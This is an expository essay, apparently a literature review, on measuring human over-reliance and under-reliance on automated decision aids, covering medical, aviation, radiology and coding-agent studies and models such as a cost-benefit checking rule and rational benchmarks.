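Asking people for a first answer before they see the advice rules out weak automation bias, where people follow the aid without looking at anything else. It leaves only cases in which they look and then defer. Raees and Papangelis list "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept advice, among the methods that improved reliance. Asking for a first answer probably has a similar effect, so this two-step design may understate how often people accept wrong advice in ordinary work.

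The first answer may not be independent of the aid either. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) had 46 people diagnose fictitious patients with help from an AI system, and observed that repeated use could influence the answers people gave before seeing the advice. Suppose a doctor has gradually learned from a program to overlook a certain allergy. The doctor's first answer is wrong in the same way as the program's suggestion, so the case counts as an agreement and is excluded from both ratios.

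Researchers can partly correct for the effects of asking for a first answer. Rosbach and colleagues' two-week gap makes people less likely to anchor on that answer, but people are inconsistent, and some of the 38 overturned answers might have changed without any advice. Schoeffer and colleagues describe a statistical model that Tejeda and colleagues (2022) built to infer how much people rely on advice without asking them for a first answer. Researchers comparing two versions of a program need neither remedy, as long as asking for a first answer affects the results for both versions about equally. Using a rate from a two-step experiment to estimate what happens on a ward is riskier.

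### Different verdicts on the same decision

Researchers who agree on the correct answer can still disagree about what counts as over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis found three views in the 22 studies. Ten studies took what they call the traditional view, which considers only whether the advice and the final answer were right. Ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach. Two used a "dominance" view, developed by Cabitza and colleagues (2023), which asks whether the technology's influence was beneficial or detrimental. The three views classify the eight possible combinations as follows:

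| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Schemmer and colleagues | Dominance view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Under-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
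| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Over-reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

When a doctor drops a wrong answer for the program's right one, this counts as appropriate reliance under the first two views but as "beneficial over-reliance" under the third. The first row causes more trouble in practice because, under the traditional view, an error that the doctor was going to make anyway is attributed to over-reliance. A control group or a record of the doctor's first answer is supposed to prevent this confusion.

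Studies that define an over-reliance error the same way can still report different rates because they use different denominators, so it helps to check these before comparing rates. The doctor in the earlier example switched to wrong advice four times. That is 40% of the 10 cases in which the doctor was right and the program wrong, the denominator Schemmer and colleagues would use. It is 13% of the 30 disagreements, the denominator in Raees and Papangelis's formula, and 4% of all 100 patients, the denominator Rosbach and colleagues use.

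### Agreeing more without judging better

Some studies report only how often people agree with the aid, which counts accepting right advice and accepting wrong advice together. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of an AI system that makes ten yes-or-no recommendations, seven of them right, to a person who accepts seven. If the person accepts exactly the seven right ones, all ten decisions are correct. If the person accepts all three wrong ones and four of the right ones, only four decisions are correct. So with the same 70% agreement rate, accuracy can range from 40% to 100%. Someone who accepted 70% of the recommendations at random would average 58%.

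The fix is to report acceptance of right and wrong advice separately. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) show why this is worth doing in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the system's overall verdict. Another also saw its separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, with explanations.

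The second group made more correct decisions (66.9% against 61.8%), mostly because they agreed with the system more often and it was usually right. They accepted right advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). Adding each group's two rates and subtracting 1 gives 0.13 for the second group and 0.12 for the first, so the extra information barely changed how well people distinguished right advice from wrong.

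Showing people the separate verdicts changed their behaviour only when the two verdicts matched. In those cases, the share of wrong advice they rejected fell from 37.5% to 25%. They seem to have treated a match as confirmation, although Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the system was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts matched.

### Judging by hindsight

Anyone who accepted all the advice about the cars would have been right 75% of the time, more often than either group. Under the correct-answer standard, that person would still have over-relied on every wrong recommendation. Using the standard therefore means judging people by information they didn't have when they decided, which is the most serious objection to it.

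Suppose a doctor and the program disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions. The program is right on 90 of them, and nothing in the charts shows which ones. A doctor who always accepts the program's answer makes 10 errors, all from over-reliance. A doctor who rejects 10 answers at random will, on average, accept 9 wrong answers and reject 9 right ones, making 18 errors in total even though one fewer comes from over-reliance.

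Measures of under-reliance have the same problem. Schemmer and colleagues describe the low RAIR in their experiment as severe under-reliance. But the AI was right on only half of the reviews, while participants' own first answers were right about 55% of the time. Unless participants could tell which advice was good, they were better off keeping their own answers.

Schemmer and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They distinguish random errors, which nobody can detect, from systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise, and they intend their measure for tasks with a substantial share of systematic errors. They also accept that a perfect score is probably out of reach, and propose a practical target in which the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. But this target also has a hindsight problem. If a more accurate program makes only undetectable errors,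 a doctor can at best match it, and that doctor's reliance would still count as inappropriate.

Undetectable errors matter less in comparisons. If two groups see the same cases and the same advice, both face the same undetectable errors, so a difference between their acceptance rates is still some evidence of how they used the advice. This supports experiments that compare two designs, but it doesn't justify concluding that doctors over-rely on advice from the fact that they accepted 40% of wrong suggestions, since perhaps nobody could have caught those errors.

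To support that kind of claim, researchers have to know what people could have found out. They can calculate the best score a rational decision-maker could get from the available information, or they can build evidence against the wrong advice into the task. In the flight simulator, the gauges were always right and the students knew it, so they could have caught every wrong directive. Patients' charts are rarely so reliable, and checking them takes time that a doctor could spend on other patients.

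## Comparing how much people check with how much they should

Checking takes time and attention, so there is an optimal amount of it, and a doctor who checks the prescribing program exactly that much will still sometimes accept a wrong suggestion. In 2000, Neville Moray, the researcher who objected to the word "complacency", and the engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki used this point to propose a standard. They argued that researchers should compare how often people check an automated system with how often they should check it, because a missed failure doesn't by itself prove that someone checked too little.

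### Watching for faults while doing two other jobs

Moray and Inagaki were criticising a well-known experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. In it, 40 people did three tasks at once in a flight simulation: tracking a target by hand, managing fuel and watching for system malfunctions. An automatic routine dealt with most of the malfunctions, and people had to catch the ones it missed. The routine caught a constant share, either high or low, for some participants, while for others the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

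People using a routine with constant reliability detected 33% of its failures, while people using one with variable reliability detected 82%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When people had no other task, they detected nearly all the failures, however reliable the routine was. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that constant reliability makes people complacent.

The single-task result shows that anyone looking at the right part of the screen could see the failures. With three tasks, people have to look elsewhere much of the time. As an invented example, suppose a failure stays visible for 10 seconds and a person looks for one every 30 seconds. If failures begin at random moments, this person will catch 10/30 of them, or 33%. More generally, someone who looks every *τ* seconds for a failure that stays visible for *T* seconds will catch a share *T*/*τ*, up to a maximum of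 1. If nobody can look more often than every 30 seconds without neglecting the other tasks, even a perfect operator would miss two failures in three.

In a 2003 paper, Moray therefore classified people by how often they check. Someone who checks less often than the optimal rate is complacent, and someone who checks more often is sceptical. Someone who checks at the optimal rate is "eutactic", from Greek words meaning "well arranged", even if a failure slips through. (Moray and Inagaki also thought that the word "complacent" blames operators for what may be poor design, in a passage that Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes.)

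The constant group, who caught only 33% of failures, may still have checked too little. The variable group had the same three tasks and caught far more, so the constant group could probably have caught more too. Whether they should have depends on how much the extra checking would have harmed their other tasks, and on whether the variable group had a better reason to check because their automated routine repeatedly became less reliable. Detection rates don't show either of these, so Moray's standard requires an independent way to calculate the optimal rate of checking.

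### The sampling theorem as an optimum

One candidate standard for how often people should check comes from the sampling theorem in signal theory. If a signal contains no frequency above *W* cycles per second, 2*W* evenly spaced samples per second are enough to reconstruct it. For example, if the fastest movement of a needle on a dial takes 20 seconds per cycle, *W* = 0.05 and one look every 10 seconds is enough. Looking more often adds no information, but someone who looks less often can lose track of the needle.

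People do seem to adjust their looking in roughly this way. *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) describes an experiment in which John Senders had five people watch six dials. How often they glanced at a dial increased linearly with the bandwidth of its needle (the range of frequencies in its movement).

However, the theorem is hard to apply outside the laboratory. An operator usually needs to know only whether a needle has left the safe range, not where it is at every moment, so it makes sense to look more often when the needle is near the edge of that range. Eisma and colleagues point out that Senders didn't record the needles' positions in sync with people's eye movements, so the experiment couldn't show whether people did this.

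Many failures also have no bandwidth, because there is no gradual movement to follow when an autopilot disconnects or a program suggests the wrong drug. The theorem doesn't account for the effort of looking or the harm from missing a change, either. If ten dials each need a look every two seconds, the operator has to look five times per second, which is more than anyone can manage, and the theorem gives no way to choose which dial to neglect.

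### When a check is worth its cost

A simpler rule compares the benefit of a check with its cost. Let *p* be the chance that the aid is wrong, *q* the chance that a check catches the error, *L* the loss from an error that nobody catches, and *c* the cost of checking. Someone who accepts the aid's answer without checking has an expected loss of *pL*. Someone who checks pays *c* and still suffers the errors that the check misses, so the expected loss is *c* + *p*(1 − *q*)*L*. Checking is better when

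*c* + *p*(1 − *q*)*L* < *pL*,

which simplifies to

*pqL* > *c*.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the loss *L* is 100, the cost *c* of a check is 5 and the chance *q* of catching an error is 80%. If the prescribing program is wrong 10% of the time, a check is worth 0.10 × 0.80 × 100 = 8, so the doctor should check. If it is wrong only 4% of the time, a check is worth 3.2, so the doctor should not. The break-even error rate is *c*/(*qL*) = 5/80, or 6.25%.

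At the 4% error rate, a doctor who follows this rule accepts all 40 of the wrong suggestions in every 1,000. This is the maximum possible over-reliance when measured against the correct answer. But the loss from those errors is 4,000, while the loss from checking everything would be 5,800, made up of 5,000 in effort and 800 from the eight errors that slipped through.

Whether the doctor should check depends on how much an error would matter. If the loss is 1,000 instead of 100, the break-even error rate falls to about 0.6%, and the doctor should check a program that is wrong 4% of the time. A doctor could reasonably open the allergy record before prescribing penicillin but accept the same program's choice between tablets and capsules without checking, so an average rate of checking would hide this difference.

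The chance of error also varies from case to case, and sometimes the aid estimates it. In *Cooperative Human-Computer Decision Making*, people had to accept or reject an automated diagnosis of a network problem, and could examine information about the network first. When the aid's stated confidence was high, people examined fewer pieces of information and were more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. Counting the accepted errors would suggest automation bias, but under the checking rule this could be the right response if the aid's confident diagnoses were wrong less often than its others.

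The rule requires knowing *p*, which people usually have to learn from experience. Suppose a doctor begins by treating every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After checking *n* suggestions, all of them correct, the doctor should estimate the chance that the next one is wrong at 1/(*n* + 2). With the invented costs above, this estimate falls below the break-even rate after 15 correct suggestions, and the doctor stops checking.

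But a doctor who stops checking also stops learning how reliable the program is, so the doctor's estimate will stay the same even if an update makes the program much worse. A check is therefore worth more than *pqL*, since it also helps show whether future suggestions need checking. I think this is the best argument for spot checks of a program with an excellent record. Someone who never makes them may well be complacent, even if each skipped check, taken alone, was not worth making.

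The optimal amount of checking also depends on whose effort and harm are counted. In a 2012 conference paper discussed by Aerossurance, Gemma Innes-Jones describes operators as weighing the lower workload from reduced monitoring against the perceived risk of an automation failure. When a doctor skips a check, the doctor saves time but the patient suffers any reaction. If the doctor counts all of the effort and only part of the harm, the amount of checking that suits the doctor will be lower than the amount that is best overall. Moray's labels depend on which of these amounts is treated as the optimum.

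The rule only covers whether to check the evidence. Once someone has seen both the evidence and the aid's advice, the rational benchmark determines how much weight the advice should get.

### Measuring where people look

In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency*, Bagheri and Jamieson tried to calculate the best way to divide attention in a simulation with the same three tasks that Parasuraman and colleagues had used. They estimated how performance on each task gets worse as people look at it less often. For example, five operators each performed the tracking task while looking at fixed intervals, and the performance loss was the share of time they spent outside the target area. Bagheri and Jamieson then looked for the division of attention with the lowest overall loss, allowing one look per second across the three tasks.

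The best strategy was to look at the automated monitoring task every 4.3 seconds, the tracking task every 1.5 seconds and the fuel task every 8.5 seconds. Bagheri and Jamieson treat this strategy as a reference point rather than a target, because real operators also have to look away from the screen to use the keyboard.

They compared the optimum with eye-tracking data from 24 people who had worked with the simulation for two hours. Each ten-minute block had 16 malfunctions. The automation corrected 14 of them (87.5%) in every block for one group and nine (56.25%) in every block for another. For the other two groups, it switched between these levels.

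The group whose automation was constantly highly reliable looked at the monitoring task significantly less than the other groups and less than the optimum, and also detected fewer failures. That seems to be the evidence of complacency that Moray had asked for. The other groups checked more without doing worse elsewhere, since reliability had no detectable effect on how well people did the tracking and fuel tasks.

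However, the high-reliability group began to monitor more efficiently after the first three blocks, and by the eighth it monitored about as well as the other groups. Bagheri and Jamieson conclude that these people weren't complacent, because complacency should grow as people use reliable automation for longer. I think this changes the definition. On Moray's definition, people who checked too little in the early blocks were complacent in those blocks, even if they improved later.

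A more serious problem is that the optimum was almost the same for both levels of reliability, although under the checking rule people should check a more reliable system less. This happened because Bagheri and Jamieson measured poor monitoring by the percentage of automation failures missed. Missing half of them counts as 50% whether a block contains two failures or seven. If they had counted the number of failures missed, missing half would have counted as one failure with the reliable automation and three and a half with the unreliable one, and the optimum would have shifted towards checking the reliable one less often.

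Someone who looks every 4.3 seconds looks about 140 times in ten minutes, which is about 20 looks per failure with the less reliable automation and about 70 with the more reliable one. Bagheri and Jamieson acknowledge that people with reliable automation "look for nothing" more often, and that their model accounts for this only indirectly, through what people might miss on the other tasks. So the high-reliability group may have been close to eutactic by a standard that takes into account how rare failures are, even if it was complacent by one that doesn't.

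The choice between these two standards also affects how to interpret *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019). In this experiment, 96 people monitored several automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. Eye tracking showed that they divided their attention roughly equally among the displays. That could be the right strategy for catching the same percentage of failures on each display. But to catch as many failures as possible, they should have looked more at the 70% display, which failed six times as often as the 95% one. By that standard, people were both too complacent about the 70% display and too sceptical of the 95% one.

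People in this experiment also failed to notice the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. This fits the idea that checking takes effort, since people can catch a false alarm with one check when it sounds, but a silent miss can happen at any time, so catching it requires constant monitoring. Because omission errors usually take far more work to avoid than commission errors, they are weaker evidence of complacency.

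### Checking everything and still getting it wrong

When an aid gives a specific answer, researchers can count the pieces of information that people open before accepting it. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) did this with a simulation of the life-support system in a space capsule. When something broke, an aid diagnosed the fault. Participants could verify the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow meters and graphs, which otherwise stayed hidden. Since each fault had known symptoms, the experimenters could list the readings that a person needed to confirm the diagnosis. They then calculated

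verification = (necessary readings opened) / (all necessary readings).

In that experiment, 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and most of these errors came from people who had not checked everything they needed to. This supports the view that automation bias consists largely of checking too little.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) gave 42 engineering students one of three versions of the aid, while another 14 worked without it. They told the aided students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and instructed them to check each diagnosis before starting a repair. The aid correctly diagnosed 18 faults in a row, then misdiagnosed the next one.

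While the aid was right, the students opened an average of 93.5% of the necessary readings. But when it gave a wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 accepted it, and 11 of those 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Of the 14 unaided students, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

By the number of readings they opened, these 11 students were eutactic. They differed from the students who caught the error in how long they looked. Students who caught it spent more time on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace.

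To find out what such people had noticed, Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 students. They stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked which readings the student had opened and what they showed. Eleven students had accepted it, and they had reached the error by three routes:

- **Too little checking:** six students had not opened all the necessary readings.
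- **Looking without seeing:** four had opened all of them but couldn't correctly report what they showed. Three of these students said that the flow of nitrogen was normal, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when it was actually much lower.
- **Discounting:** one had opened all the readings and reported the contradiction correctly, but followed the aid anyway. This student couldn't give a clear reason.

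In the checking rule, looking without seeing corresponds to a low value of *q*, because the person checks but has little chance of catching an error. It doesn't quite fit either weak automation bias (not looking) or strong automation bias (looking and then deferring). If inattention reduces *q* from 80% to 30% in the invented example, checking a program that is wrong 10% of the time is worth 3 instead of 8, which is too little to justify the check. To prevent such errors, a hospital would do better to make the contradiction easier to notice than to require more checks like these, which would waste the doctors' time.

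The evidence for this route depends partly on what the students remembered. They may have seen the low nitrogen flow and later remembered it as normal because they had accepted the diagnosis, much as some pilots remembered signs of an engine fire that the simulator had never displayed. Only four of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis couldn't recall all the readings, so the questions weren't too hard in general. But these 77 had noticed a contradiction, which would have made the readings more memorable. The timing data from the first experiment are more convincing because they don't depend on recall. The second experiment had only 11 errors, so the proportions for the three routes are very uncertain.

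### Whether complete checking is the best amount

Manzey and colleagues describe their list of necessary readings as a model of eutactic behaviour. Their model treats a verification score of 100% as optimal, although Moray argued that the best amount of checking is often less than the maximum. A full check is the right standard only if the effort it takes is small compared with the harm from the errors it prevents.

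The students' behaviour suggests that they considered how much work each check took. In the first experiment, they opened 97.6% of the necessary readings for faults that needed two readings, and 93.1% for faults that needed three or four. For the most complex faults, which also required them to intervene in the system and watch the result, they completed 91.1% of the steps. Over time they also stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, which Manzey and colleagues describe as an optimisation. Someone following the checking rule would make the same kinds of cuts, dropping the checks that take the most work or bring the least benefit.

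A lazy person would make them too. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to measure errors and delays on one scale, for example by paying participants for correct repairs and deducting money for each second of delay. The experimenter could then calculate whether skipping a two-minute check was a good decision. In the life-support experiments, students received a flat €70 and were instructed to verify every diagnosis. A student who skipped a check disobeyed the instruction, but we don't know whether the check was worth making.

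The effect of seeing the aid fail can also be interpreted in two ways. In the second experiment, half the students had experienced an earlier wrong diagnosis. Only two of these 44 accepted the later one, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen the aid fail. Among students who worked with the aid for two hours, those who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the rest. Manzey and colleagues regard experiencing a failure as a countermeasure to automation bias. But a failure is also evidence that the aid can fail, and someone who sees one should raise their estimate of *p* and check more. The students who had seen no failures may have been responding sensibly to the evidence they had.

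Students' trust in the aid recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking it at the higher level. A trust questionnaire would not have detected this lasting change. Letting people experience a failure during training seems to reduce the errors considerably, at least over a few hours in a laboratory. This qualifies the claim in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias.

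### Letting coding agents run

Programmers who use coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files and run commands for a user, now choose many times a day whether to check the agent's actions. Many of these agents can ask for permission before each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of its agent, Claude Code, let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for newer users.

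The increase in interruptions suggests that many users have switched from approving each action to watching the agent work and stepping in when something looks wrong. Approvals alone could therefore overstate how complacent users become. But part of the increase may have other causes. Users who have turned off permission requests can no longer stop a bad action by refusing permission, so they have to interrupt. Experienced users may also assign harder tasks, on which the agent goes wrong more often.

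Under the checking rule, reviewing every action is hard to justify when most are easy to undo. If an agent edits a file badly and the user has a saved copy, *L* is small, and a test at the end may catch the mistake with less effort than 50 separate approvals. If the agent deletes a database that has no backup, the loss is large and the user may not be able to interrupt it in time. A user who turns off all permission requests could therefore be eutactic for the edits and complacent about the database in the same session. To tell whether users check too little, researchers would need to know which actions they let through without looking, how much harm the bad ones did, and how long it would have taken to catch them.

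## Comparing people with a rational decision-maker

A doctor who has read the chart and still disagrees with the program has to choose between their own answer and the program's. A rational decision-maker would weigh the evidence in the chart against the program's record with similar patients and choose the answer with the better expected outcome. Following the program more often than a rational decision-maker would is over-reliance, but accepting a wrong suggestion is not over-reliance if it was the best choice given the information available.

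### Too little reliance and too much in the same results

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) identify a contradiction in research on AI advice that is the main reason to adopt this standard. People with an AI system often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. They could have scored higher by following the AI every time, which suggests that they relied on it too little. But when researchers score the same decisions in hindsight, most of the lost accuracy comes from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people relied on it too much.

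For example, suppose a program is right in 80 of its 100 disagreements with a doctor. The doctor can't tell which 80, and accepts 90 of the program's answers at random. On average, the doctor makes 26 errors, 18 of them by accepting wrong advice. Accepting every answer would have led to only 20 errors, but the hospital might respond to the 18 by training its doctors to be more sceptical.

According to Guo and colleagues, hindsight scoring mixes up two problems. A person may misjudge how often the AI is right, or may know how often it is right but misjudge when to follow it. Showing people the AI's accuracy might solve the first problem, while the second probably calls for clearer information about each case or more motivation to think about it.

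Hindsight scoring also treats all errors alike. A doctor who wrongly follows the program gets the same score whether its answer was nearly as likely to be right as the doctor's own or almost certainly wrong. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld proposed in 2023 that researchers grade people's strategies instead of their outcomes, and Guo and colleagues later supplied formulas for doing so.

### From the reliance level to the best possible score

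The formulas treat each decision as a choice between two answers, the AI's and the one the person gives before seeing it. They start from the reliance level, written as a probability:

*γ* = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's first answer).

A high or rising reliance level doesn't by itself show over-reliance. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI that flags pulmonary embolisms (blood clots in the lungs). At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the embolisms that the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. They may have become complacent, especially since the number of scans each of them read per month nearly doubled. Or they may have learned that the AI was usually right, in which case a rational decision-maker would have rejected fewer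 flags too. (The share of flags they accepted also includes embolisms that they would have found anyway, so it overstates their reliance level.)

To tell these explanations apart, we need to know how a rational decision-maker would have done with the same cases. Guo and colleagues define this in steps:

- The rational baseline, *R*₀, is the score from always keeping the person's answer or always taking the AI's, whichever is higher. A rational decision-maker who knew only the two averages could do no better.
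- The rational benchmark, *R*, is the expected score of a rational decision-maker who also sees each case and both answers, and knows how likely each answer is to be right in cases like it.
- The value of complementation, Δ = *R* − *R*₀, is the most that anyone could gain by choosing between the two answers case by case.
- The appropriate reliance level, *γ*ʳ, is the share of disagreements in which this decision-maker takes the AI's answer. People over-rely if *γ* is higher than *γ*ʳ and under-rely if it is lower.

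The mis-reliant benchmark, *R*ᵐ, is the best score possible for a decision-maker who relies on the program as often as the person did but chooses perfectly when to do so. Suppose a doctor follows the program in 12 of 20 disagreements. This decision-maker would rank the 20 cases by how much more likely the program is to be right than the doctor, and follow the program in the top 12.

If *B* is the score that people actually get, their shortfall has two parts:

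reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ᵐ) / Δ

discrimination loss = (*R*ᵐ − *B*) / Δ.

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. For example, if the baseline is 90% correct, the benchmark 95%, the mis-reliant benchmark 94% and the actual score 91%, the reliance loss is 0.2 and the discrimination loss is 0.6. If the two losses add up to more than 1, people did worse than they would have by always following the better of the two sources.

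Researchers need different data for each quantity:

| Quantity | Data needed |
| --- | --- |
| Reliance level *γ* | People's first answers, the AI's answers and people's final answers |
| Baseline *R*₀ | First answers, AI's answers and correct answers |
| Benchmark *R* | The same as for *R*₀, plus the information about each case that people could see |
| Actual score *B* | Final answers and correct answers |
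| Mis-reliant benchmark *R*ᵐ | All of the above |

Guo and colleagues measure both losses in points because a wrong reliance level can be harmless. For example, if the person and the AI are both guessing, every reliance level gives the same expected score.

### Three experiments rescored

Guo and colleagues applied these formulas to three well-known experiments. In the oldest, Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan (2019) asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with varying amounts of help from an AI system. Lai and Tan concluded that people did better, and trusted the AI more, when they got more information from it.

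In the reanalysis, however, people scored below the rational baseline no matter how much help they got, so they would have done better by copying the AI. The mis-reliant benchmark was also below the baseline, which means people rejected the AI's answers so often that they would have scored below it even if they had chosen perfectly which ones to reject. The rational benchmark was only slightly above the baseline because the AI was much better than the people and their answers added little. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to testing whether a person and an AI can together beat the AI alone. A small Δ also makes the losses harder to interpret, since dividing by it turns a modest shortfall in points into a large loss.

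The breakdown is still useful for comparing types of assistance. People who saw the AI's accuracy had about the same reliance loss as people who saw a heatmap of the words that influenced the AI, but a smaller discrimination loss. This is slightly puzzling, because one overall accuracy figure can't show which reviews the AI got wrong. Perhaps people who knew the figure overruled the AI only when they felt sure.

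The reanalysis of Gagan Bansal and colleagues' (2021) experiment makes a better case for the formulas. In the experiment, people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. People with the AI scored higher than either people or the AI alone, but explanations of the AI's answers didn't improve their scores further. Since the explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance.

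Guo and colleagues confirm that people followed the AI more than a rational decision-maker would have. But this lowered their performance very little, and most of their loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Some of the extra reliance may have been harmless because, with four possible answers, the person and the AI can disagree and both be wrong. A warning to trust the AI less would therefore have done little good. Guo and colleagues suggest giving people explanations that help them recognise the kinds of questions the AI tends to get wrong.

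In the third experiment, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's recommendation straight away, while others made their own prediction first. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. In the reanalysis, people who predicted first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first seems to have brought their overall reliance closer to the right level without helping them choose when to follow the AI. This result is less certain than the others because people who saw the recommendation straight away made no initial prediction, so calculating their reliance level requires an estimate of what they would have predicted.

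The AI improved people's scores when they reported the probability of re-arrest, but hardly improved them when they gave a yes-or-no prediction. An experimenter who had asked only for yes-or-no predictions might have concluded that people had learned nothing from the AI.

### How far people fall short with a reliable aid

In these reanalyses, researchers had to estimate the rational benchmark from the data, but an experimenter who builds the aid can calculate it more directly. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, asked people to judge whether images of coloured dots were mostly blue or mostly orange. In a typical image, 52% of the dots were one colour and 48% the other. In half of the scored trials, people first saw the judgment of an aid that they knew was right 93% of the time. After every image, they learned whether they had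 answered correctly.

Bartlett and McCarley measured performance with a statistic from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise. Treat "orange" as the signal. The hit rate is the share of orange images that a person calls orange, and the false-alarm rate is the share of blue images that they call orange. Sensitivity is then

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

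where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A *d*′ of 0 means guessing, and the aid had a *d*′ of 3.

They compared people's scores with seven strategies for combining two judgments. The best strategy gives each source a weight in proportion to its sensitivity. If the person and the aid make independent errors, it gives a combined sensitivity of

*d*′ = √(*d*′ₚ² + *d*′ₐ²),

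where *d*′ₚ is the person's own sensitivity and *d*′ₐ the aid's. A much simpler strategy is to copy whichever source is better. Worse still are following the aid in a random 93% of disagreements, to match its accuracy, and tossing a coin.

In the first of three experiments, people were right about 84% of the time alone and 90% with the aid, averaged over the two colours. The aid alone was right 93% of the time, and the best strategy would have reached about 96%. People therefore got only about half the possible gain, and would have done better by always copying the aid's answers. The other two experiments had similar results, although the advantage of copying the aid was less certain in the last one. In that experiment, Bartlett and McCarley awarded points for correct answers, but people still didn't come close to the best strategy.

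People's overall sensitivity was closest to that of someone who follows the aid in a random 93% of disagreements. They probably weren't doing this, though, because the aid's individual judgments influenced them much less than they would influence someone using that strategy. People also seem to have ignored information about when to trust the aid. In two of the experiments, the aid displayed a number showing how strong its evidence was, and people did no better with this number than without it.

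Other researchers have found the same inefficiency in more realistic tasks. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* replicates the finding in security screening, and *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) reports that people using the aid performed about as well as the worst strategies predict.

People seem to fall further short of a rational decision-maker's performance when an aid is more reliable. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2021) reports that people used an aid almost optimally when it was close to chance, but very inefficiently when it was highly reliable. This makes sense because ignoring a good aid sacrifices much more accuracy than ignoring one that is nearly guessing. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020)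 reviews earlier experiments in which people responded more strongly to more accurate cues, but the increase was smaller than it would have been for a rational decision-maker. By this standard, people in this line of research mostly rely too little on good aids.

### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested professionals against a similar benchmark in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays and report the probability that each patient had various conditions. The radiologists saw the X-ray either alone, with the patient's clinical history, with an AI system's probabilities, or with both.

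The experiment had three versions. In one, 159 radiologists read different patients under each of the four experimental conditions. In another, 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients under all four, with at least two weeks between readings. In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. Because most of the medical conditions have no definitive test, Agarwal and colleagues scored the answers against the average judgment of five chest specialists.

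The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but didn't improve their accuracy on average. Their accuracy improved when the AI's prediction was confident that a condition was absent, and fell when the prediction was uncertain. A rational decision-maker who knew how reliable the AI was would have gained from its predictions, or at worst lost nothing, because they could ignore any that were uninformative.

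To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with a Bayesian, an ideal reasoner who updates beliefs by the rules of probability. They described each radiologist's final estimate with the formula

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(odds from own evidence).

The odds are the probability that the patient has the condition divided by the probability that they don't. The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction would be if the condition were present than if it were absent. A Bayesian has *b* = *d* = 1 and counts only what the AI adds to what they already know. Agarwal and colleagues define automation bias as *b* > *d*, which means a person gives the AI too much weight relative to their own evidence. They call the reverse, *b* < *d*, automation neglect.

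The estimated weights come from the two versions of the experiment in which the same radiologist read the same patient with and without the AI. A machine-learning model estimated what a Bayesian would have concluded from the radiologist's unaided reading and the AI's prediction.

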